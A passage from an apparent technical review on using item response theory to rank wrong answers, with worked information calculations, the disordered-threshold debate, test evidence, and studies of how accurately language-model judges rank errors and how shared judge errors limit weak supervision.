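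Hemker and colleagues prove that Samejima's model also meets the condition. They show that the log-odds between grades $r-1$ and $r$ rise with ability at the rate $a(P_{r-1}+P_r)$. If $a$ is 1 and two adjacent grades of mistake together make up 5% of an examinee's answers, the log-odds between them rise by only about 0.05 per unit of ability, compared with always 1 in Masters's model. For examinees who seldom fail, the kind of mistake therefore reveals almost nothing about ability in Samejima's model, whereas in Masters's it still helps distinguish the good from the very good.

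Right answers can also mislead, because examinees can reach them by luck. Suppose beginners guess at random among four options and are right 25% of the time, while nearly everyone who half understands the topic chooses one tempting wrong option. Choosing that option is then a better sign of ability than being right, at least among people who have not mastered the topic. Lee and Jo prove that, with slopes defined as they are here, the chance of a right answer falls with ability exactly where the average slope of the ways to be wrong exceeds the average slope of the ways to be right.

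### How much information grading the errors adds

Item information, or Fisher information, measures how much one response narrows the estimate of ability. For a test of $n$ questions that each provide information $I$, the variance of a good estimate is about $1/(nI)$, so quadrupling the information halves the typical error.

In Bock's model the information has a simple form. The logarithm of the probability of answer $k$ is

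$$\log P(k \mid \theta) = a_k\theta + c_k - \log\sum_j \exp(a_j\theta + c_j)$$

Its derivative shows how strongly answer $k$ points to a higher or lower ability:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log P(k \mid \theta) = a_k - \bar a, \qquad \bar a = \sum_j P(j \mid \theta)\,a_j$$

An answer is thus evidence for higher ability if its slope is above the average slope $\bar a$ of the answers that people of this ability give. Fisher information is the average square of this derivative, which here is the variance of the slopes:

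$$I(\theta) = \sum_k P(k \mid \theta)\,(a_k - \bar a)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(a_k)$$

A variance can always be split into a part between groups and a part within them. Let the groups be right and wrong answers, and suppose there is only one right answer, with slope $a_R$. Let $\bar a_W$ be the average slope among wrong answers. Then

$$I(\theta) = \underbrace{P_R P_W (a_R - \bar a_W)^2}_{\text{right/wrong scoring}} \;+\; \underbrace{P_W \operatorname{Var}(a_k \mid \text{wrong})}_{\text{grading the errors}}$$

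$P_R$ and $P_W$ are the chances of a right and a wrong answer. The part between the groups is all the information that remains if the examiner records only whether the answer was right. The part within the wrong answers is the information that grading them adds. Lee and Jo derive a general version of this split for the information lost when the same recorded response can be given for several reasons. *Information Functions of the Generalized Partial Credit Model IRT NAEP* (Muraki, 1993) uses the information function to study what happens when an examiner merges grades.

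For the question with slopes 0, 1, 2, 3 and step parameters −1, 0 and 2, the calculation at θ = 0 goes as follows. The chance of a wrong answer is 0.946. Wrong answers have an average slope of 1.267 and a variance of 0.506, so grading them adds 0.946 × 0.506 = 0.479. Right/wrong scoring provides 0.054 × 0.946 × (3 − 1.267)² = 0.154. The total is 0.633, of which grading provides 76%. The same calculation at other abilities gives these results:

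| Ability θ | Chance of a right answer | Information from right/wrong scoring | Information added by grading errors | Total | Share from grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06% | 0.005 | 0.291 | 0.296 | 98% |
| −1 | 0.8% | 0.039 | 0.503 | 0.542 | 93% |
| 0 | 5.4% | 0.154 | 0.479 | 0.633 | 76% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 0.289 | 0.231 | 0.520 | 44% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 0.318 | 0.067 | 0.385 | 17% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 0.221 | 0.014 | 0.235 | 6% |

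Grading wrong answers matters most for people who almost never succeed. At θ = −2, scoring a hundred such questions as right or wrong would estimate ability with a typical error of about 1.5 units. Grading the wrong answers would cut that error to about 0.18, so one graded answer gives about as much information as 65 answers scored right or wrong.

At θ = 3, examinees still fail 28% of the time, but grading their wrong answers adds almost nothing because about 95% of those answers are in grade 2.

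These figures depend on the slopes. If all three kinds of wrong answer had the same slope, the grading column would contain only zeros, even if some answers were much closer to the truth than others. The variance also doesn't depend on which wrong answer the supervisor considers better. If the supervisor ranks two mistakes with slopes of 0 and 2 backwards, they still provide as much information to somebody who knows the actual slopes, but somebody who trusts the ranking will take the difference as evidence for the wrong conclusion.

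The calculation also assumes that ability is a single number. If one examinee is good at division and another at square roots, their different mistakes may reflect different skills rather than different levels of the same skill.

### The dispute over disordered thresholds

Psychometricians often call the step parameters thresholds. In the example they rise from −1 to 0 to 2, but thresholds estimated from data are sometimes out of order, and researchers have long disagreed about what that means.

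David Andrich, who developed a forerunner of Masters's model, regards disordered thresholds as a sign that the grades are not working as intended. His argument, which Tutz sets out in detail, uses essays marked Fail, Pass or Distinction. One hypothetical judge decides whether each essay deserves at least a Pass, and another independently decides whether it deserves a Distinction. A Distinction should be harder to earn, so its threshold should be higher than the threshold for a Pass. If the estimate is lower, Andrich concludes that something is wrong with the order of the grades.

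Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, answer that the order of the thresholds is separate from the order of the grades. *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a manual page for Winsteps, a program that fits these models, gives an example in which 500 of 1,000 people get grade 0, 10 get grade 1 and 490 get grade 2. The threshold between grades 0 and 1 is roughly the logarithm of 500/10, or 3.9, and the one between grades 1 and 2 is roughly the logarithm of 10/490, or −3.9. The thresholds are in reverse order only because the middle grade is rare, and the data can still fit the model perfectly. Bollmann, Berger and Tutz (2018), in *Item-Focussed Trees for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning*, give the same explanation for disordered thresholds in a personality questionnaire.

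Tutz sides with Adams and colleagues and shows where Andrich's argument introduces the order. When two judges decide independently, one can award a Distinction to an essay that the other fails. The analyst has to discard such contradictory cases to get the partial credit model from the judges' decisions. Discarding them puts the grades in order, whether or not the Distinction threshold is higher. Andrich accepts that the model does not force the thresholds to rise, but he treats their order as a property that the data should reveal. Tutz replies that data have no thresholds until somebody fits a model.

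Tutz has the stronger argument about what the model assumes, but Andrich's warning can still be useful in practice. With three grades, the middle one is the most likely only for abilities above the first threshold and below the second. If the thresholds are reversed, no ability meets both conditions, so the middle grade is not the most likely result for anyone, and an examiner may want to know why.

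When errors are ranked, the slopes determine whether a less wrong answer indicates more ability, and the thresholds affect how often that answer occurs. In the Winsteps example, getting grade 1 rather than grade 0 is as good a sign of ability as it would be if the thresholds were ordered. But so few people get grade 1 that, at θ = 0, only about 1% of the information comes from grading the errors.

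The opposite combination is worse. For example, a bad mistake could have a slope of 1, a supposedly less bad one a slope of 0, and the right answer a slope of 3. With suitable constants, the two mistakes are equally likely at θ = −1, and the less bad mistake and the right answer are equally likely at θ = 1. The crossing points are then in order, but the supposedly less bad mistake becomes rarer relative to the bad one as ability rises. An analyst who checked only the crossing points would approve a ranking that puts the two mistakes in the wrong order.

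A more direct check is to compare the average ability of the people who give each answer. *Category, Step and Threshold*, a note on Rasch models, explains that these averages are out of order when the analyst's ranking of the categories does not match the trait. The check still requires an estimate of each person's ability, which usually comes from their other answers.

### When a higher total means more ability

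Most tests add up the marks from many questions. Hemker and colleagues examined whether partial marks can be added like this. All the ordered models they studied guarantee that people with more ability tend to get higher totals. But examiners want to infer ability from the total, and the models don't fully guarantee that people with higher totals tend to have more ability.

When questions are scored right or wrong, a higher total always implies a higher expected ability under three mild conditions: the questions measure a single ability, the answers are independent of one another once that ability is fixed, and the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises. Among the models for partial marks in the study, only Masters's and its special cases guarantee this. Samejima's and Muraki's do not.

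One counterexample uses two questions that follow Samejima's model, each marked from 0 to 3, and examinees whose abilities have a standard normal distribution. Of the examinees with a total of 2, 53.6% have above-average ability, compared with only 46.4% of those with a total of 3.

In Muraki's model, people with a higher total score can be less likely to have above-average ability. In one example, each mark raises the slope by 2 on one question but by only 0.5 on a second, weaker question. Hardly anybody gets exactly one mark on the weaker question, so a total of 2 usually means two marks on that question. A total of 1 may come from a mark on the stronger question, which is much better evidence of ability. As a result, 12.1% of people with a total of 1 have above-average ability, compared with 12.0% of those with a total of 2.

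The second reversal is tiny, and Hemker and colleagues stress that they used extreme parameters to produce both. The totals are in the right order for many realistic tests, but the researchers advise users to check this for the model they have fitted. Reversals can arise only between particular totals. In every case, the group at or above a cut-off has an average ability at least as high as the group below it, because more able people are more likely to reach any given total.

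Under every parametric model in the study, a higher grade on a single question implies a higher expected ability, if the model is correct. A wrong-over-wrong pair contains two answers to the same question, so reversed totals don't affect it. They could matter if developers added up degrees of error over many questions to decide which of two AI systems is more able. Under Muraki's model, developers could prevent reversals by multiplying each question's marks by its slope before adding them, but they would need to know the slopes.

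## Evidence from tests: which wrong answers carry information

Grading wrong answers can reveal ability only if people of different ability make different mistakes. Psychometricians have looked for such differences since at least the 1960s, mostly in multiple-choice tests, where they call the wrong options distractors. They have found some, but the reported gains in measurement are modest. Part of those gains may come from the statistical models rather than from differences among the examinees.

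### What mistakes add to a test score

Several studies used Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each question shows a pattern with a piece missing and the examinee picks the piece that completes it. Jacobs and Vandeventer (1968), in *Information in Wrong Responses NICHD CPM*, ranked the wrong pieces in one version of the test by how nearly correct they were, before looking at any answers. They then scored examinees by the type of wrong piece they chose, and these scores were moderately reliable. This shows that people's mistakes are somewhat consistent, but not that they depend on ability.

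In 1976 David Thissen analyzed responses to Raven's matrices with Bock's nominal response model, which lets the data determine how each wrong option relates to ability. The aim was to understand the wrong options and improve scoring at the lower end of the scale, according to *Diagnosing a 12-Item Dataset of Raven Matrices* (Partchev, 2020). *The Use of One-, Two-, and Three-Parameter and Nominal Item Response Scoring* (Tomkowicz and Rogers, 2005) cites this study, Levine and Drasgow (1983), and Thissen, Steinberg and Fitzpatrick (1989) as evidence that using wrong answers makes estimates of ability more precise. The benefit is greatest for below-average examinees, who make more mistakes. Levine and Drasgow also found that on at least some questions, very able examinees and weak examinees chose different wrong options.

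In *Modeling Incorrect Responses to Multiple-Choice Items with Multilinear Formula Score Theory*, Drasgow, Levine and colleagues (1987) examined a 30-question arithmetic test from the US armed forces' aptitude battery. They used the answers of 2,978 examinees to estimate, at each level of ability, how often those who missed a question chose each wrong option or gave no answer. They required the resulting curves to be smooth but otherwise let them take almost any shape. To check the curves, they sorted all 11,914 people in the full dataset into 25 ability groups and compared the predicted choices with the actual ones.

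Wrong options added a moderate amount of information about examinees of low to moderately high ability, but little or none about the best, who got nearly everything right. Nobody had written the options for this purpose, so Drasgow and colleagues call the gains more or less accidental and expect better-designed options to add more.

Some of the gain could still be noise. Splitting the wrong answers into kinds can never reduce the calculated information, so random variation in an estimated curve counts as a gain. Drasgow and colleagues tested their method on 3,000 simulated examinees whose true curves they knew. It recovered the curves well wherever neighbouring ability groups contained six or more wrong answers, but unreliably where they contained fewer.

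The same study gives separate evidence that people do not choose wrong options at random. Drasgow and colleagues simulated examinees and replaced some of their answers with random ones. At some false-alarm rates, the best possible statistical test for detecting these altered records caught more than twice as many when it used which wrong options were chosen as when it used only whether each answer was right.

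### Gains that come from the model

Partial credit can seem more informative than it is. *Multiple-Choice Tests* (2014) compares two models that use the wrong options with one that scores answers only as right or wrong. The first two appeared to give more information on data from a real test, but two simulation studies confirmed that this advantage was an artefact.

Bock's formula doesn't account well for guessing. As ability falls, it predicts that a growing share of examinees choose the option with the lowest slope, until the weakest all choose that same wrong option and never the right one. Real examinees who know nothing about a four-option question may instead guess at random. About a quarter of them would then be right, and their choice among the wrong options would carry no information about ability, however large the slopes that the formula assigns.

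The second model in the comparison, the multiple-choice model, allows for a hidden group of people who don't know the answer and guess. It beat right-or-wrong scoring only when some wrong options became more popular and then less popular as ability rose, which real tests rarely show. We would expect this pattern from a partly correct answer, because beginners don't know enough to reach it and experts know enough to reject it. Its rarity suggests that ordinary multiple-choice tests contain few wrong options that mark a halfway stage of understanding.

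This criticism weakens Thissen's 1976 result more than the arithmetic study. Drasgow and colleagues allowed for guessing when they modeled the chance of a right answer, and they did not force the wrong options to follow Bock's formula.

Tomkowicz and Rogers drew samples of 4,000 students from the 1999 school-leaving examinations in social studies and chemistry in Alberta, Canada. On 35 social studies questions, they compared a plain count of right answers with scores from Bock's model. Among the strongest students, 6.7% gained more than the count's standard error of measurement under Bock's model, and 5.5% gained that much under a model that ignores which wrong option a student chose and only gives some questions more weight than others. Most of the change therefore did not come from grading the wrong answers. The study had no outside measure of ability, so it cannot show which scores were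 more accurate.

The paper identifies a threat to validity. Some questions contained an absurd option that most students could rule out. Students who are good at taking tests eliminate such options first, so avoiding one can reflect test-taking skill as well as knowledge of chemistry. A supervisor who ranks answers by who gives them could reward the same kind of skill.

Partchev also objects to grading wrong answers in examinations because examinees should know the scoring rules before they start, and a scoring model fitted afterwards changes those rules. Partchev doesn't object to studying wrong answers in research. The fairness argument doesn't apply to training an AI model either, but the statistical criticisms do.

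### How to test a claimed order

Some test designers write wrong options to represent stages of understanding. *Diagnostic Assessment With Ordered Multiple-Choice Items* (Briggs, Alonzo and colleagues, 2006) includes a question about why it gets dark at night. The right answer is that the Earth turns on its axis. Among the wrong options, a pupil who thinks the Moon blocks the Sun is at the lowest stage, one who thinks the Sun circles the Earth once a day is at a higher stage, and one who thinks the Earth circles the Sun once a day is higher still.

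Such an order is a claim about learners that an analyst can test. For the earlier question $\sqrt{9.0/0.3-5}$, whose answer is 5, a supervisor might rank the wrong answers by their distance from 5, with 4 as the least wrong, then 25, then 30 as the worst.

The analyst first groups examinees by their score on the other questions, known as the rest score. If the question being studied carries partial marks, including it in the score would build the supervisor's ranking of its wrong answers into the groups. The analyst then counts how often each group gives each wrong answer. The figures below are invented, with 1,000 examinees in each group.

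| Rest score | Answer 30 | Answer 25 | Answer 4 | Odds of 25 against 30 | Odds of 4 against 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 480 | 160 | 320 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Middle third | 300 | 300 | 150 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Highest third | 64 | 192 | 24 | 3 | 0.125 |

Answers 30 and 4 become less common from the lowest group to the highest, while answer 25 becomes more common and then less. These counts depend partly on how many people in each group are right, so the analyst compares the wrong answers with one another. The odds of 25 against 30 triple from each group to the next, so the supervisor was right to rank 25 above 30. The odds of 4 against 25 fall by a factor of four each time, so the supervisor was wrong to rank 4 above 25.

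The next step is to fit category slopes. If the groups' average abilities are −1, 0 and 1, the log-odds of 25 against 30 rise by $\ln 3$, or 1.10, for each unit of ability, and the log-odds of 4 against 25 fall by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Setting the slope of 30 to zero gives slopes of 1.10 for 25 and −0.29 for 4. The ranking by ability is therefore 25 first, 30 second and 4 last.

The analyst also has to ask whether chance could explain a reversal. The standard error of a change in log-odds between two groups is roughly the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts. For the answers 4 and 25 in the upper two groups, this is

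$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{150}+\tfrac{1}{300}+\tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{192}} \approx 0.24$$

The observed fall of 1.39 is almost six times the standard error. With a tenth as many examinees, the same fall would be less than twice the standard error, and the analyst should hesitate to treat it as real.

The analyst can merge two answers with nearly equal slopes and lose almost no information about ability. If the slopes contradict the claimed order, the analyst can reorder the answers, preferably after finding out why able people make the supposedly worse mistake. The analyst then needs to check either change on new examinees, because a rule chosen to fit one sample partly fits chance patterns in that sample. This is a concern even with a lot of data. Lee and Jo analysed between 2.5 and 9.1 million answers in each subject of the 2015 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They let the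 data determine how many distinct routes led to right and wrong answers on each question, then repeated the analysis on seven random subsets of the students. The number of routes was the same every time for 58% of the reading questions, 72% of the science questions and 68% of the mathematics questions.

In one of the science questions, about a weather balloon, the right option is that its material cannot stretch any farther. Of the students who got the question wrong, 79% chose the option that the pressure inside increases. Lee and Jo sorted students into tenths by rest score. The other two wrong options became steadily less popular from the weakest tenth to the strongest, while the pressure option was most popular in the sixth tenth, where 68% chose it. So the pressure option is less wrong than the other two in the psychometric sense, at least up to the middle of the range.

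This is not the same as being on the way to the right answer, because in the same graph the share of right answers falls to 16% in the third tenth before it recovers. Some of the weakest students are right, perhaps by guessing, and students who know a little more give the pressure answer. Lee and Jo chose the balloon question because it shows such a dip clearly, so it isn't evidence of how common dips are.

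### Testing an order without an answer key

The rest score requires an answer key for the other questions. If none exists, an analyst could use a panel of examinees whose relative ability is known from elsewhere, such as first-year and final-year students, or chess players with different ratings, and compare how often the stronger and weaker members give each answer. This needs no key to the question itself, but it assumes that whatever makes some members stronger also matters for that question.

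Without some outside information of this kind, the scale can easily come out reversed. When Lee and Jo fitted their flexible model to 810 simulated datasets, the scale was reversed in 513 of them. It was reversed in none once they required higher ability to mean better performance on the test as a whole. An analyst can impose that requirement only if they know which answers count as better.

A panel can also mislead if its strongest members are too weak. If the panel for the balloon question came only from the first and third tenths of students, the pressure answer would be more common in the third tenth than in the first, and the right answer less common. Somebody without the answer key would conclude that the pressure answer was the better of the two. Only students from further up the range would correct the mistake. For a question beyond everyone's competence, there may be no such students,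 and the answer that becomes more common towards the top of the panel could be a sophisticated error.

A panel can still rank two answers that are both known to be wrong, for instance because each contradicts a fact in the question, but it cannot show that the answer it prefers is closer to the truth.

### Language models as examinees

Language models are convenient test subjects because a developer can ask a model thousands of questions and often read the probability it gives to every option, whereas a person usually reveals only one choice. Dividing the probability of one wrong option by that of another gives the model's odds of choosing the first over the second.

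Researchers already use item response theory to shorten tests for models. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. But scoring each answer only as right or wrong discards information about which wrong answer the model chose, which matters for ranking errors.

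Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a model may choose a multiple-choice answer because it is the least incorrect option rather than because it is distinctly correct. They see this as a problem for measuring ability, since the model might treat several options as correct. The result is more hopeful for ranking mistakes, because it suggests that models order options by how wrong they are. However, somebody else wrote those options, and they may differ from the mistakes a model makes when it writes freely.

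Models do not choose wrong answers at random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

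Strong models may share an error because they all absorbed the same misconception from similar training text, not because it is the least wrong answer. The answer key may also be wrong. Partchev notes that a curve that falls with ability in the middle of the range is typical of questions with a wrong key. On such a question, the "mistake" that strong examinees favour is the right answer. An analyst who finds a wrong option with an unusually high slope should therefore check the key before ranking the answers.

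### Errors that become more common with ability

The best-known early example in language models is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful. Larger models imitate human writing better, including the false things people often write, so a false answer to these questions could indicate a more capable model.

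McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. When Wei and colleagues (2022) tested still larger models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, performance kept falling on only four of the tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved with size. The trend can also depend on training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes only a slight improvement over GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA* before training on human feedback, and a large one afterwards.

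These results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are not evidence that today's stronger models are less truthful. The fall and recovery still matters for ranking errors because it follows the same pattern as the balloon question. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have seen the mistake become more common as capability increased, and might have marked it as the better answer. A ranking estimated on one range of models therefore needs retesting when stronger models arrive.

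### Whether models share one ability scale

All these comparisons assume that models can be ranked by ability, which is a reasonable approximation at the level of whole benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a small number of underlying dimensions account for most of the differences in benchmark scores among roughly a hundred models. But there is still more than one dimension, and agreement about total scores doesn't guarantee agreement about which mistake is worse.

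A statistical model will produce a single scale even when there are several abilities. Lee and Jo point out that fitting a one-dimensional model to examinees with several skills gives the path through those skills that the test supports best. They combined PISA's reading, science and mathematics questions and traced such a path through the three separate abilities. A test with more mathematics questions could give a different path, which could change the order of some mistakes.

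Fifty models fine-tuned from the same original are much less informative than fifty unrelated ones, because they inherit many of the same errors. An analyst who counts the fine-tuned models as independent will be too confident in the slopes.

Developers can check a ranking by estimating the slopes separately for each family of models. If the answer 25 becomes more common relative to 30 as models improve in every family, the order probably reflects something about the task. If 25 becomes more common relative to 30 in one family but less common in another, a developer should not use the first family's ranking to train a model from the second.

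## How well a supervisor can rank errors it could not correct

A supervisor who has no panel of stronger and weaker examinees has to rank wrong answers by judging the answers themselves. Language models that do this are only modestly more accurate than chance, except on pairs where they judge the difference to be large. Training can tolerate a judge that errs nearly half the time if its mistakes are random. Mistakes that a judge makes consistently, or that other judges share, do much more damage.

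### When ranking is easier than solving

A supervisor can add up road distances on a map or count broken rules without solving the problem. If a school needs an exam timetable in which no pupil has two exams at once, someone who could never build one can still rank a timetable with 3 clashes above one with 40. Contradictions can help too. If a biography dates its subject's graduation before her birth, a supervisor who doesn't know who she was can still tell that at least one of the dates is false.

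These checks let the supervisor examine one part of an answer at a time, without needing the whole solution. They stop helping when both answers pass every check the supervisor knows. Two diagnoses may each fit all the symptoms that a lay person can look up, and ranking them then takes the same medical knowledge as making the diagnosis. The number of violations can also be a poor measure of how far an answer is from a solution. Moving one large exam might remove all 40 clashes from one timetable, while the timetable with 3 clashes might need rebuilding from scratch.

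Two wrong answers are also harder to rank than a right answer and a wrong one, since the supervisor has to find the flaws in both and decide which are worse.

### Ranking accuracy in four tasks

Yao and colleagues measured how well language models rank wrong answers on their four tasks: filling blanks, finding routes, writing biographies and answering commonsense questions. Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers discarded the correct answers and paired the rest, so a question that a model failed ten times gave 45 pairs. The same three models then judged the answers, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with their wrongness proxies.

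The table shows the average accuracy of five methods for ranking a pair, where guessing would give 50%. For every method except pairwise judging, the figure covers only the 10% of pairs with the widest gap on that method's own measure.

| Method | Which answer ranks higher | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The longer one | 47.4% |
| Token probability | The one whose full text the judge finds more probable | 55.4% |
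| Pairwise judging | The one the judge picks in both orders of presentation | 56.4% |
| Answer frequency | The one the generator gave more often in ten attempts | 56.6% |
| Scoring | The one with the higher correctness score from 0 to 5 | 61.9% |

Mean accuracy across all methods, judges and tasks was 55.3%. The best result was 70.9%, from GPT-4o's scores on the tenth of pairs with the widest margins. Its accuracy fell to 64.1% on the half with the widest margins and to 39.3% on all pairs. The last figure is below 50% because GPT-4o often gave two answers the same score, which the researchers counted as an error. A developer who wants accurate rankings from this method therefore has to discard most of the pairs.

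Pairwise judging depended heavily on which answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 59.8% of pairs, Llama3-8B on 28.6% and GPT-3.5 on 12.8%. Discarding the inconsistent verdicts raised average accuracy from 51.7% to 56.4%.

GPT-4o was worse at ranking its own mistakes. Yao and colleagues report a drop of 21.1% with scoring and 19.7% with pairwise judging, apparently relative to its accuracy on other models' answers. This is probably because a model often judges its own wrong answers to be correct. The judges were instructed to assess correctness but not told that every answer was wrong, so a judge would have given a high score to any mistake of its own that it still judged correct.

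Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, averaged 64.9% accuracy in ranking GPT-4o's wrong answers. This suggests that a weak judge can help with a stronger model's errors if it does not share them, but the figure is fragile. It weights the four tasks equally, and the 80% for filling blanks seems to be based on about five pairs, since GPT-4o made few mistakes there. Without that task the average is 59.8%. GPT-4o still had difficulty with its own answers in the other three tasks, where its scores ranked about 56% of its own pairs correctly, compared with 67% of the other models' pairs.

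Judges that could solve more of a task's questions ranked its errors better, while judges that were more confident in their own answers ranked them worse. Ranking accuracy therefore tends to be lowest on the tasks a judge is least able to solve, where developers most need rankings. The accuracy of GPT-4o's widest-margin scores fell from 70.9% to 54.1% on a harder set of graph problems and chess puzzles. The best result on that set was 64.2%, from GPT-3.5 with pairwise judging, which counts only the pairs where the judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped positions.

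Very wrong answers were the hardest to tell apart. In the puzzle with three blanks, GPT-4o's widest-margin scores ranked an answer with two correct blanks above one with a single correct blank 86.7% of the time, but ranked one correct blank above none only 52.9% of the time. Ranking was also easier when one of the answers was fully correct. GPT-4o ranked three correct blanks above one in 94.0% of pairs and two above none in 82.9%, although the gap is two blanks in both cases.

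### Marking physics without a solution

These judges date from 2024 or earlier. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models marked answers to 771 university exam questions without seeing a solution. The rank correlations between their marks and those of the people who had set the questions ran from 0.61 to 0.69, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. If marks followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 would mean that about 75% of pairs of answers were in the right order.

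That is better than most of the results above, but the task was easier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, many of which were right, and the correlation compares answers to different questions. A model that marks without being given a solution may still be able to produce one. Models of this generation can solve many such questions, so the result is better evidence about marking than about ranking errors beyond the marker's ability.

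Another part of the study comes closer to that situation by giving the models false solutions to 1,151 school and textbook questions, for example with a sign flipped or a number ten times too large. The five models' combined marks were off by an average of 12.7% of the available marks when they had no solution, and 31.6% when they had a false one. The rank correlation fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.77. A judge that is mistaken about the right answer can apparently still rank many answers sensibly.

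For essays, by contrast, the models' ranking bore almost no relation to the human ranking, even after the researchers showed the models five example scripts with marks. The examples cut the average error from 9.6–25.1 marks out of 100 to 3.0–5.9, because they taught the models what marks are usual. A judge can therefore look accurate on average and still be useless for ranking. But the five human markers, all with experience of the module, barely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.054 between pairs of markers. The models' low agreement with them is therefore little evidence of how well the models rank essays.

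### Why a judge that is right 55% of the time can be enough

Suppose that an ideal judge would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that a weak supervisor flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. A label favours A if the ideal judge preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the ideal judge preferred B and a flip did occur. The new probability is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

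Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the favoured answer in each pair stays the same and the pairs keep their order by strength of preference.

Detecting a preference takes more labels when some are flipped. If 45% of labels are flipped, a preference of 0.6 becomes 0.51, so its margin over an even split shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin a tenth as wide takes about a hundred times as many labels.

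A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can also correct the loss. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use one such correction, called robust DPO. Let $\ell$ be the loss for a pair as labelled and $\ell_{\text{rev}}$ the loss with the two answers exchanged. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

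To see why it works, take a pair whose proper loss is $\ell$. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise $\ell$ and $\ell_{\text{rev}}$ change places in the formula. On average the two terms in $\ell_{\text{rev}}$ cancel, and $\ell$ has the coefficient

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$$

So the average is the loss that clean labels would have given. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, however, the formula multiplies $\ell$ by 5.5 and $\ell_{\text{rev}}$ by −4.5, so any single label has a large and erratic influence. The correction removes the bias that the flips cause but still needs many labels.

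The alternative is to collect several judgments of the same pair and take the majority. If 101 judgments are independent and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.55^{k}\; 0.45^{101-k} \approx 0.84$$

Training can do something similar without repeating any pair. If the less wrong answer in each of a thousand different pairs is the one that uses units consistently, and the supervisor labels 550 of the pairs correctly, the labels still favour consistent units.

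The argument fails when flips are not random. A supervisor who always prefers the longer answer has an $\varepsilon$ of 1 on every pair where the longer answer is worse. On those pairs $p'$ equals $1-p$, so more labels only make the student more confident in the reversed preference.

### Errors that judges share

Averaging over judges has the same limit. Suppose that each judge is right 70% of the time on 70% of pairs, but only 20% of the time on the other 30% because of a common misconception. Each judge is then right on 55% of pairs overall, as before. A majority vote of 101 judges will be right on almost all of the first group, but pooling lowers accuracy on the second group from 20% to almost zero. The total is about 70% instead of 84%, and adding judges cannot raise it further.

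Averaging independent runs of one judge shrinks the random fluctuation in its scores but leaves its systematic error unchanged, as Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*.

A developer also cannot find an error that all the supervisors share by looking for disagreement between them. If two thermometers read 19 and 21 degrees, the true temperature may be 20, with errors of −1 and +1, or 25, with errors of −6 and −4. More generally, as Li and Cai (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the supervisors' answers unchanged. A developer therefore cannot tell such cases apart, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

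The measured overlap between AI judges is large. Kim and colleagues found that two models which are both wrong often give the same wrong answer, but they studied models taking tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied models as judges. It compared three language models with Jev, which works more like a classifier and returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. All four graded the same essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria, and their grades were checked against human ones.

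The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded texts. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%. That baseline is well above zero because it allows for habits such as grading everything low. A second classifier-like model, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result, with 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

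Some of these errors may not be errors, because the graders disagreed in 62 of the 72 cases where several people had graded the text. Confident errors are also an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points in six of the sets and by 9 points in the seventh. The judges were also assigning grades, not ranking two wrong answers, so the overlap could be different for such rankings.

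Still, pooling judges helped little, as this overlap would suggest. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel of judges that was clearly more accurate than its best member. In the physics study, the average of five models' marks had a rank correlation of 0.696 with the exam setters' marks, against 0.690 for the best single model. A panel of AI judges is therefore very unlike the 101 independent judges in the calculation, even when different companies built the models.

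### Training strong students on a weak supervisor's preferences

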